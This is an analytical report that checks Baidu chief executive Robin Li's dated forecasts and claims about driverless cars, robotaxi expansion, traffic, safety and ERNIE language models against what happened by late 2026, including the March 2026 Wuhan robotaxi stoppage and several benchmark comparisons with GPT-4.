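# Robin Li's forecasts on AI and autonomous driving, and how they turned out

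## Who Robin Li is and how his forecasts can be checked

Robin Li (Li Yanhong) co-founded Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, in 2000 and is its chairman and chief executive. Since the mid-2010s he has made public predictions, many with specific dates, about driverless cars, language models, AI applications and jobs. For most of its history, Baidu has made its money from advertising beside search results. Li told Campbell (2026), in *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, that machine learning began to play a part in ranking search results around 2010 and that Baidu began investing seriously in AI around 2012. The company started its driving project in 2013 and released the first of its ERNIE language models in 2019. Its driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

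Revenue from Baidu's older business, advertising, fell by 22% in a year to 11.9 billion yuan, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), a newspaper report on Baidu's third quarter. That was about 48% of the revenue of Baidu's "general business", which excludes its video service iQIYI, down from 62% a year earlier. Products that Baidu classes as AI-powered brought in 13.2 billion yuan, or about 53%. (The shares overlap because Baidu counts advertising built on AI agents and digital humans in both.) So Li sells the things whose future he forecasts, and a listener who expects driverless taxis to arrive soon has a reason to buy Baidu's shares or sign a contract with it. Li also had a large personal stake in January 2026, with 18.6% of the shares and 59.9% of the votes, according to Baidu's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. These figures include shares owned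 by Baidu employees who have given him their votes.

An interest of this kind is a reason to expect dates that are too early, though it does not make a forecast wrong. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while most others, including professional-grade "superforecasters", AI researchers and the public, had expected too little progress. According to Todd, reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

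Li sometimes says things that don't obviously help Baidu. He told Campbell that China was probably two or three generations behind the United States in AI chips, although Baidu had just announced its own chip. Such remarks deserve somewhat more trust than his sales talk, but only somewhat, because he added that he would very much like access to Nvidia's best chips, which US export rules keep from him.

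### Forecasts, plans and claims

Checking a forecast requires its exact wording, the date it was made, a deadline, and an outcome that outsiders can observe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts that were easy to check because they named the scores AI would reach in 2025 on several fixed tests. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Even so, one result changed after publication, when Epoch AI raised its figure for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

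Chief executives seldom make forecasts that can be fully checked. In November 2025, when Campbell asked whether the business of building large models would soon shrink to a couple of dominant companies, Li replied, "Eventually, I think so." The outcome is observable enough, but Li gave no deadline by which the forecast could be judged wrong.

The kind of statement also matters. A forecast is about what will happen in the world, a plan is about what Baidu will do, and a claim is about how things stand when the speaker makes it. Securities law does not distinguish forecasts from plans. In the standard warning attached to its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) counts plans, beliefs and expectations as "forward-looking statements", including those its officers make aloud. In its annual report, Baidu cautions investors against relying on them unduly.

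Judging someone's foresight requires separating plans from forecasts. A plan can fail because the world turned out differently, or because the company changed its mind or ran short of money. A successful plan shows that a large firm carried out its own decision, which is less impressive than correctly predicting what regulators, rivals and customers will do. Still, Li's plans carry more weight than a vice-president's, because he holds a majority of the votes and few people at Baidu can overrule him.

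Claims about the present cause a different confusion, because listeners tend to hear them as forecasts. In the same interview, Li said robotaxi technology was at a "tipping point" and Baidu was ready to deploy its cars on a massive scale in congested cities, wherever regulators allow it. Taken literally, this is a claim about November 2025, but a listener will probably conclude that such cars are about to be everywhere. Even if the statement were a forecast, the condition about regulators would protect it, because Baidu could cite missing permits if the cars failed to appear. The condition is a real one. Li explained that some US states let a company run driverless cars unless a rule forbids it, whereas in China the company needs a rule that permits it. But a forecaster who names a date for driverless cars has to forecast the permits too.

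### Driverless in what sense?

Automated driving is usually measured on a six-level scale that SAE International, an engineers' standards body, first issued in January 2014, before the earliest of Li's driving forecasts. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and at Level 2 it handles both while the human keeps watching the road. Levels 0 to 2 are only "driver support", as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains, and automated driving starts at Level 3. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions but must hand control back to the human when it cannot continue. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over, but works only within set areas or conditions, for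 example in one district of a city and not in heavy snow. Level 5 would work wherever a human could drive. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying or invited passengers on public roads.

SAE International assigns the level of automation by the roles the designers intended for the human and the machine, regardless of what either does on a given day. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver. A Level 4 vehicle may or may not have someone behind the wheel. During tests it often has a safety driver, a person in the vehicle who can take control if the automated system fails. *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), from the industry consortium AVSC, covers how companies should choose, train and periodically re-evaluate safety drivers when they test Level 4 and Level 5 systems on public roads.

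A taxi with a paid safety driver saves no wages, so companies that report honestly count fully driverless distance separately from total autonomous distance. Baidu does this. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 350 million kilometres autonomously, of which it describes more than 240 million as fully driverless. A fully driverless ride has no safety driver in the vehicle, though staff may help remotely. They may only confirm that the car may cross a line to get round a parked lorry, or they may steer it from a desk, which means that the car still has a driver.

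Forecasts about self-driving cars often use three phrases, and a company can satisfy each one in an easy way or a hard way.

| Phrase | Weak sense | Strong sense |
|---|---|---|
| "On public roads" | A fixed loop on a campus or in a park that admits the public | Ordinary streets, in mixed traffic, across much of a city |
| "Mass production" | One factory run of identical vehicles, perhaps a few dozen | Tens of thousands of vehicles a year |
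| "Commercial use" | One paying customer, such as a park operator | A service that any member of the public can pay to use, at fares that could cover its costs |

SAE International's definition of "on-road" includes parking areas and private campuses if the public may enter them, so the weak sense of "on public roads" is a reasonable one.

Suppose that in 2015 a firm promises driverless cars on public roads, in mass production and in commercial use, by 2020. By the end of 2020, it has 50 shuttles in parks, each carrying eight people round a fixed loop at the speed of a bicycle. The shuttles have no drivers, the paths are open to visitors, all 50 shuttles came off the same production line, and the parks pay rent for them. The firm has kept every part of its promise under the table's middle column and none under the right-hand column. It can announce success without lying, but someone who put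 off buying a car because of the promise would justifiably feel cheated.

The fair reading of the phrase depends on what the speaker said around it. The 50 shuttles would count in full if the firm had spoken from the start of a small trial in parks, but not if it had promised cars that families could buy. At least one of Baidu's early plans was modest in this way. Korosec (2016), in *Baidu Wants to Bring Self-Driving Cars to the Masses by 2021*, reported that the company planned to have an autonomous shuttle running on public roads in China by the end of 2018, at first on a limited route. That plan should be judged only against a limited route.

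### How language models are compared

Forecasts and claims about language models usually compare one model with another ("as good as", "a year behind"), so whether they are judged correct depends on how the models are compared. Three methods are common.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score several models. Every model faces the same questions, and others can often repeat the test. However, a benchmark measures only what is in the set, and a model may have seen the questions, or similar ones, during training. Companies also choose which results to advertise. According to 杨, Baidu's results for the third quarter of 2026 include a first place for its office assistant on one benchmark of research skills. That is evidence about the assistant's research skills, but little evidence about how it would do on the many benchmarks Baidu did not mention.

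In a blind vote, a user types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Organisers turn many thousands of these choices into a ranking. Voters do not know which model wrote each answer, so a famous name gives no advantage, and the requests are ones people actually wanted to make. The ranking measures preference, so a fluent, agreeable answer can beat a correct one. Votes from people who write mostly in English also reveal little about a model's Chinese. Rankings change within weeks, so a claim to first place needs a date and the name of the ranking. Li told Campbell that ERNIE had been "rated number one for creative writing" without giving a date or naming the ranking.

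The weakest evidence is a company's own demonstration, which is how Li presented ERNIE 4.0 in October 2023. A demonstration shows that the model can do a task at least once, on a request the company picked. It does not show how often the model fails or how a rival would have handled the same request. A demonstration can still disprove a claim that the task is impossible.

### Who said it, and in which words

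Li makes many of his forecasts in Chinese, and English translations can make them sound bolder than they were. *Liangchan* (量产) is usually translated as "mass production", but Chinese carmakers use it for any move from prototypes to series production, however short the series. *Wuren jiashi* (无人驾驶), literally "driving with no person", is often translated as "driverless", but Chinese speakers also apply it loosely to cars with a safety driver aboard.

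Editing can similarly distort a quotation within one language. In November 2026 two Chinese outlets quoted Li on the same quarterly results. In 中国商报, he concedes that the advertising business is under pressure before he praises the AI strategy, but the concession is missing from 杨's version. Li's interview with Campbell was in English, and the printed text has him saying that in America "the state" invests hugely in general-purpose AI, while the transcript of the video has "they". Either could be a mishearing. Differences this small can change the meaning of a forecast ("will" or "could", "some cities" or "cities"), so the original recording or a full transcript is more reliable than a headline.

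Retellings often credit Li with what other Baidu executives said, perhaps because he is the only one foreign readers know. The best-known driving promise of 2016, that Baidu would mass-produce autonomous vehicles within five years, came from Wang Jing, then the senior vice-president in charge of the driving project. Korosec names Wang in the first lines of her article, but the headline mentions only "Baidu", so readers could easily attribute the promise to Li as chief executive. Li is responsible for his company's plans in a general way, but his record as a forecaster should include only what he said himself.

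### The five verdicts

Each of Li's forecasts gets one of five verdicts:

- Met: the outcome came by the deadline, in the sense that an ordinary listener would have given the words at the time.
- Met only in a weak sense: the outcome fits the words, but only on a narrow reading, as with the 50 shuttles.
- Missed: the deadline passed without the outcome. If it came later the verdict stays the same, but the length of the delay matters, since a forecast that was a year early is far better than one that was ten years early.
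- Still open: the deadline lies beyond December 2026.
- Too vague to judge: the wording fits almost any outcome, or sets no deadline. A forecast without a deadline can come true but can never fail.

This report gives plans the same verdicts as forecasts and attributes each plan to whoever announced it. A claim about the present is "met" if it was true on the day it was made, so a test of the models available at the time counts as evidence, but a better model that Baidu released a year later does not.

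## Driverless cars: the forecasts of 2015 to 2018 and the roads up to 2026

In 2016, the Baidu executives Wang Jing and Jennifer Li, the chief financial officer, both promised driverless cars and gave dates. Robin Li gave his own dates in November 2017. In March 2018 he publicly disagreed with Miao Wei, then China's minister of industry and information technology, who expected a longer wait. Robin Li later made forecasts about cities, traffic jams and safety as well.

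| Speaker | Date | Forecast, plan or claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Jing | June 2016 | Baidu will mass-produce autonomous vehicles in five years | June 2021 | Met only in a weak sense |
| Jennifer Li | September 2016 | Vehicle on sale or in paid use in three years, mass production in five | 2019 and 2021 | Met only in a weak sense |
| Robin Li | November 2017 | Self-driving minibuses with King Long, mass-produced and on trial in designated areas | End of July 2018 | Met only in a weak sense |
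| Robin Li | November 2017 | Self-driving cars with JAC and BAIC, then with Chery | 2019, then 2020 | Missed |
| Miao Wei | March 2018 | Large-scale commercial use in eight to ten years | March 2026 to March 2028 | Still open |
| Robin Li | March 2018 | "Totally autonomous cars" on the roads in three to five years | March 2023 | Met |
| Robin Li | March 2018 | Large-scale commercial use "might" come sooner than Miao expected | Before March 2026 | Too vague to judge |
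| Robin Li | December 2021 | Apollo Go in 65 cities | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Robin Li | December 2021 | Apollo Go in 100 cities | End of 2030 | Still open |
| Robin Li | January 2023 | No need for traffic restrictions in the largest cities | End of 2026 | Still open |
| Robin Li | January 2023 | Congestion largely solved | End of 2031 | Still open |
| Robin Li | November 2026 | Robotaxis' safety record is about ten times that of human drivers | None (claim) | Too vague to judge |

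### Minibuses and cars

In March 2016, Baidu wanted to release a self-driving vehicle in less than three years (Addady, 2016, *Chinese Tech Giant Baidu to Bring Self-Driving Cars to the U.S*). Andrew Ng, who then led its Silicon Valley office, said the car might not have a steering wheel. Wang's promise of mass production followed in June. In September, Jennifer Li told a conference in Hong Kong that Baidu wanted its vehicle "commercialized in three years, and mass production in five years".

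Cendrowski (2016), in *Baidu Again Promises Its Driverless Cars Are Coming Soon*, gave the dates as 2018 and 2020, although three and five years from September 2016 are 2019 and 2021. The earlier dates would fit if Baidu was counting from December 2015, when it announced a fully autonomous 30-kilometre test drive. Neither Cendrowski nor Korosec quotes Robin Li on any of this.

Li himself shortened the timetable at Baidu's annual conference in November 2017. He said most people expected mass production in 2020, but for Baidu 2020 was "not good enough" (Yicai Global, 2017). He joked that the police had already ticketed him for riding in a driverless car on Beijing's fifth ring road, so mass production could not be far off. King Long, a bus maker in Xiamen, would build autonomous minibuses and start small trials in late July 2018. China Daily's *Baidu self-driving tech hits road in '18* (2017)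 adds that the buses would run in designated areas, and that cars made with JAC and BAIC would follow in 2019 and one with Chery in 2020. *Baidu autonomous vehicles to be produced in 2018* (Catherine, 2017), a trade-press report on the same speech, did not mention that the buses would be limited to designated areas.

The minibuses arrived roughly on time. In early July 2018 Baidu announced that King Long had built the hundredth of them, which had no steering wheel, and by November visitors could ride one in Haidian Park in Beijing. Like the 50 shuttles in the earlier example, the hundred buses fit the promise only on a narrow reading, since few listeners would call them mass production. They are also the best evidence that the promises by Wang and Jennifer Li came true at all, since neither had spoken of designated areas and small trials, as Robin Li at least had.

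Li's forecast for driverless cars is easier to judge because he explained in March 2018 what he meant. According to AFP's *China to see driverless cars in '3-5 years'* (2018), he told reporters that the owner of the 2019 car could eat hotpot or sing on the highway during a trip from Beijing to Shanghai, and would take the wheel again on leaving it. That requires at least Level 3 automation. Cars with weaker driver assistance went on sale much earlier, but their drivers still had to watch the road. China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, about six years later than Li had forecast. One was from a BAIC brand, and both were restricted to set stretches of road.

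### Li against the minister

Li made his most important driving forecast on 15 March 2018, at the annual meeting of a political advisory body he belonged to. AFP quotes him as believing that in three to five years "totally autonomous cars will make their appearance on the roads". China Daily's *Self-driving cars may appear sooner than expected* (2018) reported that he expected fully autonomous vehicles on "highways and urban roads" in the same period. Caixin Global's *Driverless Cars to Operate on Public Roads In Next Few Years* (2018) reported that at a forum in Beijing that month he gave a timeline of five years and said people would find the cars safer than human-driven ones.

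Li's March 2018 forecast of three to five years gave a window of March 2021 to March 2023. In August 2022 two large cities allowed Baidu to run a ride-hailing service with no driver or safety supervisor in the vehicle, according to Wang and Yu (2023), in *Baidu’s Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence*. The cities were Wuhan and Chongqing. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, also dates the start of fully driverless commercial service in Wuhan to that month. Li was therefore right about both the technology and the permits, with about seven months to spare, and the cars ran on city streets among ordinary traffic. He had said only that "totally autonomous" cars would "make their appearance", so the forecast holds even though these were Level 4 cars confined to set areas, not cars that could go anywhere, as some listeners might have expected.

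Whether Miao was wrong depends on which report of him is accurate. AFP reported him as saying that self-driving cars would become a reality only in eight to ten years, because of constraints related to security. If so, his forecast was at least three and a half years too late. China Daily reported that he gave eight to ten years for "large-scale commercial application", which is a different event, and if that is accurate, both men could be right. Li's forecast does best if "on the roads" means that a member of the public can hail a driverless car somewhere in China, and Miao's if it means that such cars are a normal part of transport.

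But Li also addressed Miao's stricter test, large-scale commercial use, saying, "We believe we might achieve that goal ahead of schedule." The verdict is "too vague to judge" because he said "might". Without that word, the forecast would probably have been a miss.

Baidu does not publish the size of its fleet, but its ride counts allow a rough estimate. In its first-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reports a peak of just over 350,000 fully driverless rides a week in March 2026, or about 50,000 a day. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) puts the daily peak in Wuhan at 20 rides per car. At that rate, 2,500 cars would have been enough. Most cars probably did fewer rides, so the fleet was probably larger, though likely still in the thousands. Morgan Stanley expects China could have a million robotaxis by 2035, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating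 road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

The commercial half of the test looks somewhat better. In August 2025 Li said that Apollo Go had broken even per vehicle in Wuhan. According to 虎嗅网, this means that a car's fares covered its direct operating costs, not that Apollo Go as a whole made money. It helped that Baidu priced its sixth-generation car at 204,600 yuan, 60% less than the previous model. Miao's deadline is March 2028, and he will have a good case if operations in other large cities break even by then.

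### Sixty-five cities

On 27 December 2021, at Baidu's developer conference, Li said that Apollo Go would be in 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030. The headline reporting this appears in DoNews' *萝卜快跑*, a list of the outlet's stories about the service. By February 2026 the number was 26, according to Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). Even that overstates the result, because Baidu counts its "global footprint", which includes cities where it is only testing. Of the 30 cities Baidu claimed in October 2026, Dubai has a fully driverless commercial service, while London has road tests and Hong Kong has driverless tests on its airport island.

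This was more a plan than a forecast, since Li can decide where Baidu sends its cars, though not how much each new city costs. According to 虎嗅网, engineers adapt the software to local roads, the company applies for a permit at each stage, and the operations team builds pick-up points and charging, repair and rescue services from scratch. Demand also has to be dense enough to keep the cars busy.

The number of cities understates how much Apollo Go grew. It gave 115,000 rides in the quarter before Li's 2021 speech and 3.4 million fully driverless ones in the last quarter of 2025, about thirty times as many. Li himself now seems to put ridership ahead of adding cities. On the third-quarter 2026 results call, he said that Apollo Go would concentrate on the cities with the strongest demand and make fuller use of its cars. That is probably good business, but it makes 100 cities by 2030 unlikely.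 Baidu would have to add about 17 cities a year, and it added four between February and October 2026.

### Traffic restrictions and jams

Li based his traffic forecast on software that times traffic lights according to the actual flow of vehicles, not on driverless cars. In a speech that Wang and Yu translated, he said that "intelligent transportation" would end the need for traffic restrictions in China's first-tier cities (the largest and richest, such as Beijing and Shanghai) before 2027, and that better traffic efficiency could largely solve congestion before 2032. The translators' summary also includes restrictions on buying cars, which their abridged translation of the speech does not mention. Li said the software raised traffic efficiency by 15% to 30%, and that Baidu's system was in use in 63 cities.

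His numbers make the first half of the forecast more plausible than it sounds. For years, Beijing has barred about a fifth of private cars from its main roads each weekday, based on the last digit of the number plate. Ending that rule would raise the share of cars allowed out from 80% to 100%, an increase of a quarter, which a 15% to 30% gain in efficiency might roughly absorb. But people drive more when roads are emptier, and cities that dropped their limits on car purchases would also have more cars. This objection is stronger for the second half of the forecast, because a one-off gain of 30% cannot keep up with traffic that keeps growing.

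The first deadline is 31 December 2026. Li forecast that cities would no longer need restrictions, so he could argue that a city which still has them doesn't need them, but an ordinary listener would have expected cities to lift the restrictions.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The first quarter of 2026 seemed to confirm Li's optimism. Apollo Go gave 3.2 million fully driverless rides, slightly fewer than in the previous quarter, but its total rides rose more than 120% from a year earlier. Wuhan was the centre of the business, with a service area of 3,000 square kilometres.

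On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars across Wuhan stopped in the road. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100, many of them on the city's ring roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives "at least 100". Cars behind ran into some of the stopped vehicles. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them. Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure and reported no injuries.

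According to 凤凰网科技, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" in which a car that cannot be sure of driving safely stops where it is. That rule is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but when a hundred cars follow it at once, some of them on fast roads, it creates the danger it was designed to avoid. The emergency staff also could not cope with so many calls. One passenger told reporters that the help button connected within seconds, but 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes another who pressed it repeatedly without success and phoned more than 20 times before anyone answered. FintecDaily noted that by early September Baidu had still not published the exact cause or what it had changed.

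Four months earlier, Li had told Campbell that Baidu was ready to deploy its cars on a massive scale in congested cities. The stoppage counts more against that claim than against his 2018 forecast, because a fleet that depends on one cloud connection becomes riskier as it grows. Chinese regulators evidently saw this risk too. A draft national standard completed in June 2026 requires an automated car to handle the situation on its own when communications or remote help fail.

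The authorities also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits and ordered companies to check their own systems. The freeze lasted several months, until July, and permits then resumed gradually. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, reported on 23 July that China was authorising robotaxis again. Days later, Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, wrote that Momenta, a rival of Baidu, had received a test licence in Shenzhen.

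The suspension lasted longer in Wuhan itself, and reports conflict on when it began and ended. Customer service confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders throughout the city. Yet 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, wrote on 26 June that residents had last seen the cars nearly two months before, which would be late April. Some cars may have kept driving without passengers for a few weeks. On 3 August 凤凰网科技 reported that people could again call a car in three districts. A month later FintecDaily found that passengers were completing trips in one of them, the economic development zone, while in another, Caidian, the app took orders but no car came. At the end of November, 虎嗅网 cited local officials as saying that Apollo Go was carrying out road tests in the development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. These accounts are consistent if officials count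 the rides since August as part of the tests. The safest conclusion is that some people in the suburbs have been able to ride since early August, but that full commercial service had not returned by late November.

The damage is hard to measure from Baidu's published figures. Its first-quarter release, dated seven weeks after the stoppage, does not mention Wuhan in its section on robotaxis. The second-quarter release does not give the number of rides for the quarter, nor do the third-quarter highlights that 杨 lists. The running totals for distance suggest a drop, rising by about 30 million kilometres between late February and mid-May but by only about 20 million between mid-May and mid-August. Baidu rounds these totals, so the true drop could be smaller or larger. Its cars then drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, so the fleet as a whole seems to have recovered before Wuhan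 did. Fully driverless orders in Shenzhen grew by about 170% over the previous quarter, but without the number of cars there, outsiders cannot tell whether each car became busier.

### "Ten times" as safe

On 17 November 2026, at an APEC business summit in Shenzhen, Li said that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year and that robotaxis in operation have a safety record about ten times that of human drivers. 凤凰网科技's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026) and 珠江新闻's *李彦宏称AI的终极价值在应用 无人驾驶安全10倍人类司机* (2026) both apply the safety claim to robotaxis in general, while the headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) applies it to Apollo Go.

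Neither Chinese report gives data behind the number. For robotaxis in general, Li may have been thinking of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which has reported roughly 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. For Apollo Go, the claim has no visible support. In its results announcements, Baidu claims an "outstanding safety record" and gives the distance driven but not the number of crashes, so readers can't calculate a crash rate. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same districts and at the same hours, using the same definition of a crash.

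Deaths alone could not yet settle the matter. Apollo Go had driven about 240 million kilometres without a safety driver by August 2026. If nobody had died in that distance, a standard statistical rule would put the true rate, with 95% confidence, below three divided by the distance, or 12.5 deaths per billion kilometres. The rate on roads in the United States is about eight per billion. Even a record without a death would therefore not prove that the cars are safer than American drivers, and proving them ten times as safe would take nearly four billion kilometres without a death. China's roads are probably more dangerous than America's, which would shorten the required distance, but not to 240 million kilometres. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so Baidu could probably test the claim with those if it published them.

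A crash rate would still leave out most of what happened in Wuhan. No injuries were reported, so the 31 March incident adds nothing to the injury rate, and many counting methods would attribute the rear-end collisions to the drivers behind. Passengers stuck on an elevated road do not appear in the figures, and neither would an ambulance caught in the jam. Vehicles that share software and a cloud connection can also all fail together, whereas one human driver's illness or mistake rarely stops a hundred cars at once. A safety record suited to robotaxis would therefore also include stoppages, with the number of cars in each and how long their passengers waited for help.

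## Language models: the 2023 claim to match GPT-4 and the later statements on the gap between models

Most of what Robin Li has said about language models is about the present, and none of the statements below came with a deadline.

| Speaker | Date | Forecast, plan or claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li | October 2023 | ERNIE 4.0 is "not inferior in any aspect to GPT-4" | None (claim) | Met only in a weak sense |
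| Robin Li | September 2024 | The gap between models will grow | None | Too vague to judge |
| Robin Li | September 2024 | Open models have no advantage in commercial use | None (claim) | Missed |
| Robin Li | October 2024 | Hallucination is largely solved | None (claim) | Missed |
| Baidu's management | August 2026 | ERNIE will return to the top tier | None | Too vague to judge |

### "Not inferior in any aspect"

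On 17 October 2023, at Baidu's annual conference in Beijing, Li presented ERNIE 4.0 and said it "is not inferior in any aspect to GPT-4", according to Engadget's *Baidu's CEO says its ERNIE AI 'is not inferior in any aspect'*. GPT-4, released seven months earlier, was then OpenAI's best model. Li said ERNIE had improved greatly in understanding, generation, reasoning and memory. On stage, it made a car commercial in a few minutes from a short text prompt, solved geometry problems and reworked the plot of a short story. *China's Baidu unveils new Ernie AI version to rival GPT-4* (Mo and Baptista, 2023) adds that Li emphasised the model's memory and had it write a martial arts novel in real time.

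None of this compared ERNIE with GPT-4. The reporter Li Yuan relayed figures from Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, who said that reasoning had improved three times as much as understanding, and memory twice as much. But the figures measure progress since earlier versions of ERNIE, so they don't show whether it had caught up with GPT-4.

"In any aspect" is a strong phrase, because one clear shortfall, in a single language or school subject, refutes it. But Robin Li was speaking Chinese, and his wording in the Chinese reports is milder. Li Yuan quotes him as saying 和 GPT-4 比毫不逊色, roughly "not at all inferior to GPT-4". In the South China Morning Post, Che translated the claim as "Its generalised abilities are by no means inferior". Most listeners would take that to mean the two models were about equally good overall, which allows for some weak spots.

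### ERNIE 4.0 against GPT-4

A fair test would use the version of GPT-4 available on the day of the speech. Three weeks later OpenAI released a stronger version, GPT-4 Turbo, and most of the larger comparisons include that one.

*百度文心4.0 vs OpenAI GPT-4*, a blogger's test from October 2023, is the comparison closest in time to the claim and the least formal. It gave both models eight tasks, several of them Chinese word puzzles. One puzzle asked which of the eleven uncles in a long sentence was the thief. GPT-4 got it wrong, although the tester thought any primary school pupil could solve it. On a sentence that repeats the character 行 in different senses, ERNIE gave the right meaning without explaining the individual characters, while GPT-4 explained them in detail but got two points wrong. The tester guessed that Chinese made up less than 3% of GPT-4's training data. The test can show that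 ERNIE was sometimes better in Chinese, but eight tasks chosen by one person can't establish how often.

The University of Hong Kong's business school ran a much larger comparison. Its *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* covers 14 models in Chinese and 16 in English, with both people and language models judging tasks that included open questions, summaries, translation, reasoning and role-play. ERNIE Bot 4 came first overall in Chinese, and GPT-4 Turbo had "a clear advantage" in English. One of the Chinese rankings used a judge made from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which chose the better of two answers. Any bias in that judge would probably favour answers in OpenAI's style, so it is unlikely to explain ERNIE's lead.

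The English test, from February 2024, had 59 multiple-choice reasoning questions and 299 at secondary school level, as well as university questions and attempts to trick the models into unsafe answers. HKU Business School took many questions from published exams and from MMLU, a public benchmark, so some models had probably seen them in training. This casts more doubt on the exact scores than on the finding, since Baidu could have trained on the same public questions as OpenAI.

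A third comparison, SuperBench, came from a research centre at Tsinghua University and the Zhongguancun Laboratory in March 2024, and covered 14 models. According to Huanqiu's *清华大模型报告:文心一言4.0整体表现亮眼*, ERNIE 4.0 beat GPT-4 Turbo at reading comprehension and tied with Anthropic's Claude 3 for first place in mathematics, where the GPT-4 models came fourth and fifth. It also scored more than a point above the GPT-4 models in Chinese comprehension and had the top safety score, 89.1. The runner-up in Chinese comprehension, GLM-4, comes from a company that grew out of Tsinghua, so the university had no obvious reason to flatter Baidu. Huanqiu may have had a reason, since its article reads like an advertisement and gives no result for writing code. Even so, the article describes ERNIE as close to the leading foreign models, with a narrowing gap, which is weaker than the October 2023 claim that it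 matched GPT-4.

ERNIE 4.0 was probably weaker than GPT-4 at programming. In spring 2024, the Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE gave SenseTime's SenseChat V5 a score of 80.03 on 2,194 Chinese-language questions, against 79.13 for the January version of GPT-4 Turbo. The Taiwanese article *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, which gives no score for ERNIE 4.0, notes that SenseChat was still far behind GPT-4 at programming. If the Chinese model that won the test was that far behind, ERNIE 4.0 had probably not caught up six months earlier. The comparison also depends heavily on the version of GPT-4 used. The version on OpenAI's website scored only 75.32, so the gap between the two GPT-4 versions was about four times SenseChat's winning margin.

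In *人工智能的语言优势和不足*, the psychologists 高, 党 and colleagues also compared both models with school pupils. GPT-4 scored higher than the pupils on knowledge of modern Chinese texts but lower on classical ones, and its writing scored lower for feeling and creativity. When they repeated the study with ERNIE 4, they found the same pattern, except that ERNIE's writing followed the rules of good Chinese better than the pupils' did, while GPT-4's was level with theirs.

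So Li was about right for Chinese, the language most of his audience would use, but almost certainly wrong for English. The clear lead in English was measured with GPT-4 Turbo rather than the GPT-4 of October 2023, but three weeks of updates are unlikely to explain all of it. All of these comparisons relied on examiners or model judges rather than blind votes by users, so they are weak evidence of which chatbot people would have preferred.

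### Will the gap between models grow?

Eleven months later, Li warned his own staff against claims of this kind. The news site Sina Technology published the text of his internal talk on 11 September 2024, and an English version is available as Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). When an employee asked about the view that no barriers remained between large models, Li disagreed and said that "the difference between different models will not become smaller, it will become larger." He said that every new model comes with scores that match or beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but that these scores do not prove it has caught up.

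He gave several reasons. Models differ in cost and speed as well as ability, so two that give equally good answers may not be equally useful. Developers who want a high rank guess what the tests will contain and train for it, which makes scores look closer than real performance. And the ceiling is so high that the companies that keep investing for years will pull away from the others. Li said he did not allow his engineers to compete for rankings. (A year later he was telling Campbell that ERNIE had been "rated number one for creative writing".)

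At least one paper, *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* (Sun, 2024), misreported Li's forecast as saying that the gap between Chinese models and OpenAI's would widen. In the published text of his remarks, Li mentioned OpenAI when he said that good scores do not prove a model has caught up, but his forecast was about models in general. He presumably hoped that Baidu's would be among those pulling ahead.

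Two months before the talk, Li had seemed less interested in such differences. He told a conference in Shanghai that developers should compete in applications and not in technology, according to *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024). The two positions are consistent if Li thinks that a few companies should build models and everyone else should use them. They are harder to reconcile as advice to a company choosing a model, which needs to know whether the choice matters.

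Models from DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, soon made the forecast look wrong. SemiAnalysis averages four benchmarks and sets the best result of each period at 100. On that scale, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, for anyone to download.

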